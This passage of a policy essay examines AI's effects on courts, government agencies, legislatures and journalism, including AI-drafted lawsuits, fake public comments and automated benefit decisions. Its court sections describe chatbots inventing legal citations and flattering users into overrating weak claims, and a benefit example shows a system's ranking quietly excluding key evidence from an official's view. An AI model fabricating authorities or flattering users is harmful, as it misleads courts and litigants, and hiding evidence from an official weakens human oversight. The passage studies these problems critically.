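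Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI use in 12,842 complaints from plaintiffs without lawyers, because the use itself could not be observed. The signs were sentences of similar length, words that AI systems overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so the useful figure is the increase over the earlier rate. The share of flagged complaints rose by 13.9 percentage points among those written freely and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

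One check on this method is fairly convincing. The share of complaints with all three features rose from 2.08% to 8.31%, much more than chance would produce. The close match between flagging and the number of ChatGPT users is weaker evidence, because almost anything that grew steadily over those years would have matched too.

The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse in court. Among freely written complaints, the flagged ones typically had 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the rest, and 47.8% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the rest. Cohen-Sasson found no clear difference in how often plaintiffs won, but only 47 flagged cases had reached a clear judgment.

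Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the gap. Federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, while a chatbot supplies citations and formal language more easily than those facts. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a weak claim seem strong. Timing could also account for part of the gap, because the results cover only finished cases. Flagged complaints are more recent on average, so the finished ones are more likely to have ended quickly.

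Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, avoid that problem by comparing only cases that had at least 180 days to finish. They found a similar rise in plaintiffs without lawyers but little change in how their cases ended. Of the pro se cases that finished within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. The two studies are compatible because fewer than one in five of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison were flagged, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point.

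### Whether AI caused the rise

Neither study proves that AI caused the rise, since everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. American households were falling behind on their debts, which left more people unable to pay a lawyer. The Trump administration also cut back federal enforcement in 2025, leaving more people to sue for themselves. By that October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions.

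The second explanation may account for part of the jump in 2025, but the rise started earlier. Shah and Levy report that the pro se share rose from 11.4% to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the change of administration. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of these plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, whereas financial hardship should have increased it.

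But the direct signs of AI are too few to explain the whole rise. The additional cases make up about 35% of all pro se filings since ChatGPT's release, while the flags identify AI use in about 14% of freely written complaints in two types of case. The flags miss people who used AI only for research or advice, or who rewrote its text. AI is therefore probably a large part of the cause, but nobody has established how large.

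Detection software is not conclusive either. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 200 federal complaints from each year, including some by lawyers. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark they cite for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal writing. Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints in their sample from before 2023, which partly addresses this objection. The result shows that Pangram does not raise many false alarms on legal writing, but not how much AI text it missed.

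Over 90% of American civil cases are in state and local courts, where the evidence is newer. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County that year, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings known to contain AI fabrications, but one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

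### What the courts lose and the plaintiffs gain

The rise in the number of cases understates the extra work. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the motions, responses, orders and other events that a court records in a case. In the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. There were more of these cases, and the average number of entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. The average for cases brought by lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, so both sides seem to be writing more.

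Courts cannot easily add judges to keep up with the increase in filings, because only Congress can create judgeships and it has created few since 1990. Even so, cases take no longer than they did before the pandemic. Judges may be coping well, or they may be giving each case less attention, which would be a loss of capacity that would not be measured by how long cases take.

The gain in access is real but limited. Settlements within 180 days in pro se cases rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or about two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. Nobody knows how good the settlements were, or how many of these people would have reached one some other way. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to a remedy, but adds that being heard by a court has some value even for people who lose. People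 with no earlier suit in the data filed 79.4% of flagged complaints, compared with 70.2% of other complaints, so habitual litigants do not explain the flagged ones.

Georgetown Law objects to calling these people a burden when AI is the only help they can afford. It also points out that companies use AI to file debt claims in bulk and win many of them because the defendant never responds. Courts were already coping badly with such default judgments. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) checked 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that needed correction before judgment.

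Worledge and colleagues then gave reviewers an AI assistant that cited the documents it relied on. It reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on the legal requirements that involved the most searching. These are the best results from a trial, and a working court might gain less, but the gains came in the same kind of routine screening that the new complaints create.

Courts have been slow to adopt AI tools. A plaintiff can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a court must deal with procurement, ethics rules and doubts about reliability. Cohen-Sasson recommends staff training and procedures for sorting cases, and Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or even to a new lower court that relies mostly on AI. These were still proposals more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

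### Invented citations

Courts reacted much faster to invented citations. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with such material. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025).

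*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases by late November 2026, but that new cases had become less frequent. He recorded 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that point. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and does not consider invented citations a major problem.

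The database includes only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about, so the true number is higher. Still, judges have good reasons to look for them, and the decline is evidence of a lag because it began almost three years after *Mata*. According to Charlotin's explanation, the developers did more than the courts to fix the problem.

Courts had tried several remedies. Individual judges issued standing orders on AI use, which applied to everyone appearing before them, and some of these orders required lawyers to disclose that use. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observed that the problem persisted despite those orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Judges also raised the penalties. California courts imposed sanctions of $10,000 in September 2025 and $7,500 that December, according to Daily Journal's *California's legal system is sleepwalking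 into an AI crisis*. But another judge, in a case described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), fined a lawyer only $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. In 2026 one US state changed its court rules to require that filings include verification that the authorities they cite exist, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports.

Penalties work best on lawyers, who have a licence and a reputation to protect. But about 60% of the American cases involve people without a lawyer, according to an analysis in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that these people often do not know that AI can invent a case, and that they cannot search the commercial databases that would reveal it. Fines do little to deter mistakes that people do not know they are making,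 so free checking tools, such as those the nonprofit Free Law Project builds, are more likely to help them.

Those tools deal with the easier half of the problem. In the same analysis, 53% of the errors were cases that did not exist, 26% were real cases that the filing misrepresented, and 20% were false quotations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that software can detect a nonexistent case by searching a database, but someone has to consult the opinion to detect the other kinds of error. If better tools remove the invented cases first, the remaining errors will be harder to notice, and judges will have less reason to expect them.

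### Judges who use AI

Judges have made the same mistake as lawyers. In 2025, US federal judges withdrew faulty orders that AI had helped to produce. An order from Mississippi named parties who did not exist, quoted invented law and cited an imaginary decision, according to the radio station 610 KONA's *AI In the Courtroom Leads to Epic Disasters, Thousands of Cases ‘Rejected’*. This is more serious than a lawyer's error, because an order binds people and an opposing lawyer cannot just ask the judge to ignore it. An appeal court can still correct such an order, but only if someone notices the error and appeals. In *People v. Alvarez*, a criminal case from 2025, a California appeal court reversed an order that rested partly on invented authority.

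More than 60% of federal judges had used AI at least once by April 2026, according to Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026). That figure does not distinguish between judges who tried a chatbot once and those who draft opinions with it every week. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) describes a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen that found courts using AI for judicial tasks as well as administrative ones.

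Whether a model could do a judge's job is a separate dispute, and *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites people on both sides. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have tested language models on judicial decisions, while Jonathan Choi has concluded that off-the-shelf models are unreliable judges. Eugene Volokh proposed in 2019 that people should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing contests.

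Volokh's test measures how persuasive an opinion is, which is only part of what a court needs. Invented citations persuaded the lawyers who filed them, and Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints had more citations than the rest but did worse. An opinion also has to give the judge's grounds for the decision, so that a higher court can check them. If a judge picks the outcome and a model then supplies arguments for it, the appeal court reviews reasons that may have played no part in the decision. This risk is not new, because clerks have long drafted opinions for judges. However, a judge can question a clerk about the draft, and a clerk who cannot make the argument work may tell the judge. Hartzog and Silbey's worry about lost expertise also applies, because clerks who stop drafting get less practice at spotting a bad argument.

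### Evidence made by machines

Courts also have to establish facts. AI can fabricate documents, recordings and messages, which also makes real ones easier to dismiss. CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* reports that some defence lawyers already claim that authentic recordings are fakes, a tactic known as the "deepfake defense". Erica Yew, a Californian judge, has raised the possibility of a forged vehicle title record, the kind of evidence that courts would once have accepted almost without question.

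In August 2025, a committee of the US federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for comment. Under the draft, a party that offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness would have to show that the evidence meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. This would help with software that estimates the cause of an accident, for example, but would do little about a forged text message, because the person offering it does not admit that a machine made it. The draft came almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and it would still have to go through the Supreme Court and a waiting period in Congress before taking effect.

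### Unstable rules and perfect enforcement

Kolt's own argument is about the more distant future. He supposes that AI systems more capable than people will write, interpret and enforce much of the law. They could then produce rules so quickly that nobody knows what the current law is. The rules might also be impossible to understand, or require precautions that no human could take. Kolt draws on legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz, who held that law should be stable, public and intelligible. He accepts that AI might make laws more consistent, which could strengthen the rule of law.

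Courts would struggle to correct rules that change often, because they find faults in a rule slowly. If a challenge takes a year and an agency rewrites the rule every three months, the judge ends up considering a version that no longer applies. At present, though, drafting is seldom the slowest stage. Legislatures debate and agencies consult the public, so fast drafting would unsettle the law only if governments shortened those stages too.

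A second danger could arise without such speed. Kolt expects most legal AI to run on a few underlying models, so systems with different jobs would share the same weaknesses. If a legislature drafts a law with one of these models and a judge uses the same model to interpret it, the judge is less likely to catch an error in the draft. The court is then less useful as an outside corrector, an institution that AI has changed little and that can repair damage elsewhere.

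Kolt's other main argument is about enforcement. Police and agencies detect only some violations because they have limited time and staff. AI could allow "perfect enforcement", in which the state discovers and punishes even the most minor offence. He thinks this would prevent civil disobedience against unjust laws. It could also obstruct reform through the courts, since people might face penalties before they could bring a challenge.

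The difficulty with this argument is that enforcement also produces people who challenge the law. In 1967 the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in a case brought by a couple who had grounds to sue because Virginia had strictly enforced its ban and convicted them for marrying. But the history of laws against gay sex supports Kolt. States had rarely enforced these laws against consenting adults in private, and by the time the Court struck them down in 2003, many people had come to see the conduct as ordinary. If the police had caught every offender, far fewer people could have lived openly enough to change public opinion.

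Much therefore depends on whether people can afford to contest a penalty and whether courts have time to hear them. In a hypothetical city, drivers make 100,000 illegal turns a year. The police catch 1% of them, and one in twenty ticketed drivers contests the ticket, which leads to 50 hearings. If AI cameras caught every illegal turn, drivers would make fewer, but even a tenth as many would lead to 10,000 tickets and, at the same rate of contest, 500 hearings. AI drafting would probably raise that rate, because a driver could write an appeal in minutes. This would add to the courts' workload, but it would also help keep bad rules open to challenge, provided that judges had time to read the appeals.

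## Agencies and legislatures: automated decisions, drafting and public comment

Most people who deal with the state never see a judge. An official decides whether they get a benefit, a licence or a tax bill, and the decision stands unless they contest it. Agencies therefore do much of the enforcement in the adaptation loop, while legislatures write the main rules and are supposed to step in when an agency goes wrong. Both officials and legislators depend on documents that other people prepare.

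### From the record to the signature

Suppose a mother applies for a childcare benefit, and the agency uses a language model to prepare the decision. Her file holds ninety documents.

1. The system retrieves documents. It represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and picks the thirty that lie closest to the question of whether she qualifies.
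2. It ranks the thirty and passes on the top twelve, because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. A letter in which her employer explains a gap in her working hours comes fourteenth.
3. The model summarises the twelve documents and mentions an unexplained gap.
4. It drafts a refusal that cites the correct regulation.
5. An official reads the summary and the draft, finds that they agree, and signs.

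Nobody broke a rule, and the official had full authority to decide otherwise. But the outcome depended on the ranking, which the official never saw.

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that control moves in this way whenever approving a polished draft takes much less effort than reconstructing the record behind it. The title refers to imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to concentrate power in the throne, but one person could not read everything the provinces sent. Secretaries came to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor usually approved the reply. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried documents gained power by deciding which ones arrived first. An emperor could, for example, approve a military campaign before a report of famine reached him.

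A rough calculation shows why officials would approve most drafts on trust. Suppose an official has sixty files and eight hours, and needs two minutes to approve the system's draft or forty to read the whole record. The official can read nine records in full and must approve the other 51 drafts on trust. If the official picks the nine at random, 85% of the wrong drafts will go through on average. A better choice of files would help, but the official would have to choose them from the system's own summaries. Officials also have a reason to avoid overriding the system, because they are responsible for any mistake they make by doing so, whereas if they follow it they can point to its good record.

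Niu also looks for statistical evidence in data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measures digital government with a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, and visible failure by whether the AI Incident Database recorded any incident in a country that year. A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident a year later. When there was at least one incident, the index did not predict the number of incidents per million people. Niu concludes that digital administration may keep failures out of public view.

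This is weak evidence. The main estimate falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a second model reaches it but relies on only six countries. Niu accepts that the data cannot distinguish a government that makes fewer mistakes from one that hides them better, since both have a clean public record. The database also covers AI failures of every kind, including those of private companies, which may have nothing to do with how agencies handle files. The step-by-step account is more convincing than the statistics because each step describes something that existing systems do.

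It also proposes that systems log the documents they retrieved but left out, with a standard reason for each, such as "redundant" or "too long". In the childcare example, a reviewer who looked through a few hundred logs might notice that employers' letters rarely reached the model. Other proposals are a compulsory delay before high-stakes approvals, a written counter-argument to each draft, and a safety team that can block a system's release and does not answer to the people who built it. Most of these measures slow the work down, so an agency that bought the system to save time has a reason to do without them. Niu expects them mainly where procurement rules or regulation require them.

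### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two older failures show how long it can take to correct automated decisions. Neither involved a language model.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, began in 2015 and expanded greatly in 2016. Software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked fortnightly figures, it spread the annual total evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for six months and then claimed benefits while out of work appeared to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. She then had to prove she did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Staff had previously checked such mismatches by hand. With automation, the number the agency pursued rose from about 20,000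 a year to about 20,000 a week.

The government demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no court reviewed the ruling, and the scheme continued. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a test case in the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt in that case was unlawful. The government refunded debts, and a class action won compensation. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

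Niu's claim that the software shielded ministers from the effects of the policy does not fit the history well. Newspapers were full of complaints by January 2017, a Senate committee held an inquiry that year, and government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging as early as 2014. The public noticed the harm quickly and the people in charge had the information they needed, but they did not correct the policy for about three years.

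The Dutch case is a better example of harm that stayed out of sight. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, sometimes over as little as a missing signature, and demanded back everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. In later years it used a risk-scoring system to help decide whom to investigate, and the system counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. Case officers could review each file, but Niu finds that in practice a high score created a presumption of guilt. An early official estimate put the number of parents harmed at 26,000, and the government later recognised many more. It promised them at least €30,000 each.

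The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, together with two members of parliament, uncovered much of the rest from 2018. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Until October 2019, however, the highest administrative court upheld the rule that parents must repay the full amount, so parents who appealed were likely to lose.

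That rule would have ruined families even without software, and an Australian clerk could have averaged incomes with a calculator. Automation let the agencies apply a bad policy to more people and removed some of the staff who might have objected. In both countries, most of the people who forced a correction worked outside the agency and did not use its systems.

### Automation after staff cuts

American agencies are adopting AI while short of staff. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and technology for the federal government, had cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024, according to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. MeriTalk's *GSA Unveils Elimination, Optimization, and Automation Handbook* reported in June 2026, citing official data, that 434,329 employees had left the federal government since January 2025. That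 figure does not subtract new hires.

The handbook, GSA's *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026), explicitly links the cuts to automation. It tells agencies that they "must now tackle the workload challenge associated with decreased resources" and should do so by eliminating, optimising and automating work. GSA itself aims to shift a million hours from low-value to high-value work over fiscal years 2026 and 2027.

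GSA deputy administrator Michael Lynch had counted about 400,000 hours saved through automation and another 500,000 saved by dropping or simplifying tasks by June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). He also said that about 70% of staff used AI regularly, up from about 15% at the start of the administration.

A million hours over two years is the work of about 240 full-time employees. GSA had more than 12,000 employees before the cuts and lost nearly 40% of them, or almost 5,000. Even if every hour is real, the programme makes up for about a twentieth of the lost labour. GSA reported the hours itself, and the playbook describes its earlier savings from eliminated and optimised work as unaudited estimates made before the projects began.

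The best evidence for the programme comes from GSA's finance office, where staff numbers fell from 450 to 343 during a hiring freeze between 2018 and 2020. The office certified funds on time in 95.9% of cases, up from 87.7%, and the share of overdue invoices fell from 2.58% to below 1%. This looks like a gain in capacity, though GSA selected the example and offers no comparison with a similar office. Most of the automation was simple software for repetitive steps, and some of the savings came from abolishing reports nobody needed. The office also dropped second reviews that had not been finding discrepancies. That is sensible if the reviews were useless, but expecting a second review can make the first reviewer more careful, and a count of discrepancies would not capture that benefit.

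Lynch said in April that the aim was to "not replace people" and that the smaller workforce had not slowed operations (Washington Technology, *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts*, 2026). However, the playbook's examples of suitable goals include targets for reducing staff and contractors. GSA has also started hiring again. Current and former officials said its buildings division needed significant hiring to recover from the cuts (Heckman, *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce*, 2026). By November the procurement arm wanted 1,000 new employees, many at entry level (Robles, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*, 2026).

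Politicians, not AI, caused the staff shortage, and the hiring suggests that the agency can repair part of the damage, which is consistent with a lag. In the meantime, fewer people have to check more automated work, which makes the example of the official with sixty files more realistic.

Some officials recognize the danger. In FedScoop's *GSA playing catch-up with industry on AI and tech, agency head says* (2026), Jennifer Rostami, who helps run GSA's technology service, said that the government must be conservative because it cannot introduce something whose mistakes harm the public. An official from the Department of Veterans Affairs said in the same report that her agency now decides simple matters within hours. That is a large improvement for veterans waiting for health benefits, and a more careful process that made them wait longer would also hurt them.

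### Rules drafted by AI

Some agencies have also begun to use AI to write rules. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency had built a tool to find federal regulations that the law did not require, and aimed to abolish about half of them. The housing department had already used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks.

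In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, pipelines and trucks carrying dangerous chemicals, planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini model. A presenter had told staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. Its general counsel reportedly said that the rules did not have to be perfect, or even very good, as long as they were good enough.

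Writing a rule is usually less work than justifying it. American law requires an agency to explain why it chose the rule, consider the evidence and answer significant objections, and a court can strike down the rule if the explanation is inadequate. A language model can produce such an explanation for almost any choice. If officials choose first and then use a model to write the justification, the court cannot review their real reasons, as with a judge's AI-written opinion. Engineers who draft a safety rule themselves may also discover halfway through that the evidence does not support it, an opportunity they lose if a model quickly produces the draft.

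Faster drafting could still help institutions adapt. Agencies often take years to finish a rule. An agency that could produce a sound draft in a month might respond to new harms sooner, though public consultation and court review would take as long as before.

### The case that AI can enter a bureaucracy legitimately

None of these failures follows from the technology alone. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) defend this view most carefully, in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They require human accountability, verification by staff and no harm to the bureaucracy's two purposes. These are carrying out the legislature's decisions faithfully and stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and capable over the long term.

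Schmitz and Bryson are mainly concerned with "ethics sinks", in which responsibility disappears because people assign it to a machine that cannot bear it. Accountability depends on penalties, which people respond to because they want to keep their freedom, rank and income. Developers can make an AI system respond to penalties too, but they or an attacker can remove that response at any time. Schmitz and Bryson therefore place all responsibility on people, who must have both real discretion and something to lose. The official who signs sixty drafts a day has something to lose but little real discretion, and so comes close to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system that they could not control.

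In 2025 Albania's prime minister presented Diella, a chatbot, as a "minister" responsible for fighting corruption. An Albanian technology specialist quoted by Savage Minds objected that nobody knew what data it relied on or who was responsible for maintaining it.

The condition about verification is harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They argue that staff can judge a system by its inputs and outputs without understanding how it works internally. In their example, a tool highlights disputed points in two documents, and a person can check the result because both documents are in view. In the childcare file, the error was an omission, and the official could have found it only by reading all ninety documents. Niu's log of excluded documents would make such errors easier to find. The two proposals are compatible, although Schmitz and Bryson are much more optimistic about the result.

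Schmitz and Bryson's condition about stewardship deserves more attention than it usually gets. Like the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they think an agency benefits when its officials differ in moral outlook. A strict clerk and a lenient one correct each other's excesses, and some officials will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. A single system applied to every case would remove that variety. They add that an agency needs enough employees to survive a crisis and retain its knowledge, and that a government which depends on one supplier is open to blackmail. They warn that a transparent, obedient bureaucracy would be useful to a government with bad intentions, and suggest testing systems against that possibility in advance.

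Schmitz and Bryson's argument is conceptual. They do not study an agency that has met their conditions, so they show that legitimate use is possible but not that it is likely. They also show that AI need not make an administration less accountable. A well-designed system can keep a more complete record of a decision than an overworked clerk would. Whether an agency buys such a system depends on what its leaders and its legislature demand.

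### Bills and amendments

Legislatures have started to use AI for drafting too. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to write and amend laws, and expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster.

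Nobody seems to have found anything wrong with the Porto Alegre ordinance, which dealt with a simple matter. The case shows that legislators will pass a text without asking where it came from, but they did this before AI too. A 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that, over eight years, more than 10,000 bills introduced in American state legislatures were largely copied from model texts written by interest groups. More than 2,100 of them became law. State legislators often have few staff and little time, so they accept drafts from people who have both. AI could make legislators less dependent on lobbyists by giving each of them a competent drafter, but it could also make them partly dependent on whoever builds the model.

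The investigation relied on software that compared the wording of bills. A lobbyist can now use a language model to word the same bill differently for each state, and this software would miss most of the versions. The public would then lose one of its better ways to find out who writes its laws.

Amendments are a simpler way to overload a legislature. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used software to generate about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform he opposed. The president of the Senate ruled out almost all of them, and could easily justify this because they were trivial variations on one another. A language model could write a few thousand amendments that each made a plausible point. A presiding officer could hardly dismiss them unread, and members could not debate them all. Legislatures can respond by limiting the number of amendments, as many already do, but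 strict limits also restrict members with serious objections.

### Why cheap text weakens a signal

A letter to a legislator used to show both what the writer thought and that they cared enough to spend an evening on it. Now that language models can draft the letter, it still conveys the opinion but is much weaker evidence that the writer cares.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators could tell AI-written emails from human-written ones. In a 2020 field experiment, published in *New Media & Society* in 2023, they sent 32,398 emails on six political issues to 7,132 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3 wrote the others. Legislators were about two percentage points less likely to answer the AI-written emails. On three of the issues, the difference in response rates was not statistically significant.

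A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, not that the letter changed a vote. But the result probably understates the problem today, because GPT-3 wrote much worse than current models.

Some invented numbers show how letters can change a legislator's judgement. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that many constituents strongly oppose a bill and that few do. The chance of receiving more than 500 letters is 80% if many do and 10% if few do. If that many arrive, the probability that many constituents strongly oppose the bill rises from 50% to 89%, which is 80 / (80 + 10).

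Now suppose a campaign uses writing software to send 500 letters in half of the cases where the public does not. Letters then arrive 90% of the time when many people care and 55% of the time when few do. The same 500 letters raise the probability that many people care to only 62%, or 90 / (90 + 55). Honest writers lose the most, because their letters now count for less.

The effort of writing a letter was an imperfect sign of how strongly someone felt, because it also depended on free time, education and confidence in writing. A night-shift worker who cares a great deal may never have written, and AI makes it easier for that person to do so. But letters become a less reliable sign of strong feeling when AI also makes them easy to send without caring much about the issue.

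### Public comment before and after language models

American agencies must usually invite public comments when they propose a rule. They are supposed to judge the comments by the quality of their arguments rather than by their number. Fake comments give officials and journalists a false impression of public opinion. They also add to agencies' work, because agencies must find and answer the significant points in the comments they receive.

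People were faking public comments on a large scale before language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had used software to submit 7.7 million under invented names.

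Researchers could still learn something about public opinion from the comments. Ryan Singel of Stanford removed the duplicates and form letters, which left about 800,000 comments with original wording, and 99.7% of those opposed the repeal. His method worked because writing original text still took effort. Two years later Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 distinct comments, which he submitted on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health programme. They made up more than half of all comments received, and people whom Weiss asked to pick out the fakes did no better than chance. He then told the agency so that it could disregard them.

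In a more recent case, Southern California's regional air-quality agency considered rules in 2025 to discourage gas heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for political campaigns, and the agency's board narrowly rejected the rules. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that when agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, some said they had not written anything. It is unclear how many of the comments AI had written, how many of the senders had agreed to them, or whether they changed any board member's vote. Because of this uncertainty, the agency could not tell how much opposition there was.

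### Identity checks and sampled panels

An identity check would stop people from writing under invented identities and make it much harder to impersonate real people. The federal government could build one fairly easily, since the General Services Administration runs both the website that collects comments on federal rules and Login.gov, which verifies people's identities for other services. For legislators, a check would also confirm that a writer lives in the district.

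Checking commenters' identities would not restore the evidence of effort that individual letters used to provide. A campaign could still persuade 20,000 real people to click a button and have software write a different letter for each of them. The agency would know that 20,000 people had agreed to click, which is some evidence of concern, but much weaker evidence than 20,000 letters used to be. Compulsory checks would also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who knows that a company is breaking safety rules. A reasonable compromise would be to accept anonymous comments for the facts and arguments they contain, and to count only verified ones as a measure of opinion.

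Phone calls and public hearings still take time, although AI voices are making calls easier too. Staff can also contact a random sample of the people named on the comments, as the Californian agency did. If 200 people replied and a fifth of them said they had never written, the agency could reduce its total by about a fifth without checking every comment.

Sampled panels deal with the problem more directly. The agency or legislature picks people at random, pays them, gives them evidence from several sides and asks what they think. A campaign cannot add supporters to the panel, because nobody can volunteer for it. A random sample of 1,000 people measures opinion to within about three percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about ten. Members who spend a weekend on the question also put in real effort, which a letter is no longer evidence of.

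Panels cost money, many of the people invited decline, and whoever selects the evidence can influence the result, much as the ranking step does in a benefit file. They also measure the opinion of the average person, while the most useful comment on a rule often comes from somebody unusual, such as an engineer who knows that a certain valve fails in cold weather. A random panel would almost never include that engineer. Agencies therefore still need to accept comments from anyone and find the useful ones, and several governments are trying out AI tools to sort through them.

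## Journalism: how a society notices harm from a technology

An engineer who knows that a valve fails in cold weather can comment on a proposed rule about valves. If no agency has proposed such a rule, a reporter may be the only person outside the company who will listen.

Reporters help with the first two steps of the adaptation loop, noticing a harm and agreeing on its cause, by looking for harms, checking what they find and trying to convince the public. Theranos, for example, promised to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. In 2015 John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company ran most of its tests on other companies' machines, and that former employees doubted the accuracy of its own device. He started with a tip and spent months finding employees, doctors and patients who could confirm it, while the company's lawyers threatened his sources and his paper.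 A few months after his report, federal inspectors, who had also received a complaint from a former employee, concluded that the laboratory was putting patients at risk. Theranos eventually withdrew or corrected tens of thousands of results.

This kind of reporting is expensive, and most of the people it protects never buy the paper. It also achieves little if readers get a garbled version of the story or do not believe it. AI may affect how the reporting is funded, how accurately it reaches readers and whether they believe it.

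### Fewer visits to news sites

A news site earns money by showing its visitors advertisements or selling them subscriptions. Search engines used to send it many of those visitors, because a page of results offered little more than headlines. Google's AI Overviews and chatbots such as ChatGPT instead write an answer from the text of several sites, so many users have no reason to visit the publishers that paid for the reporting.

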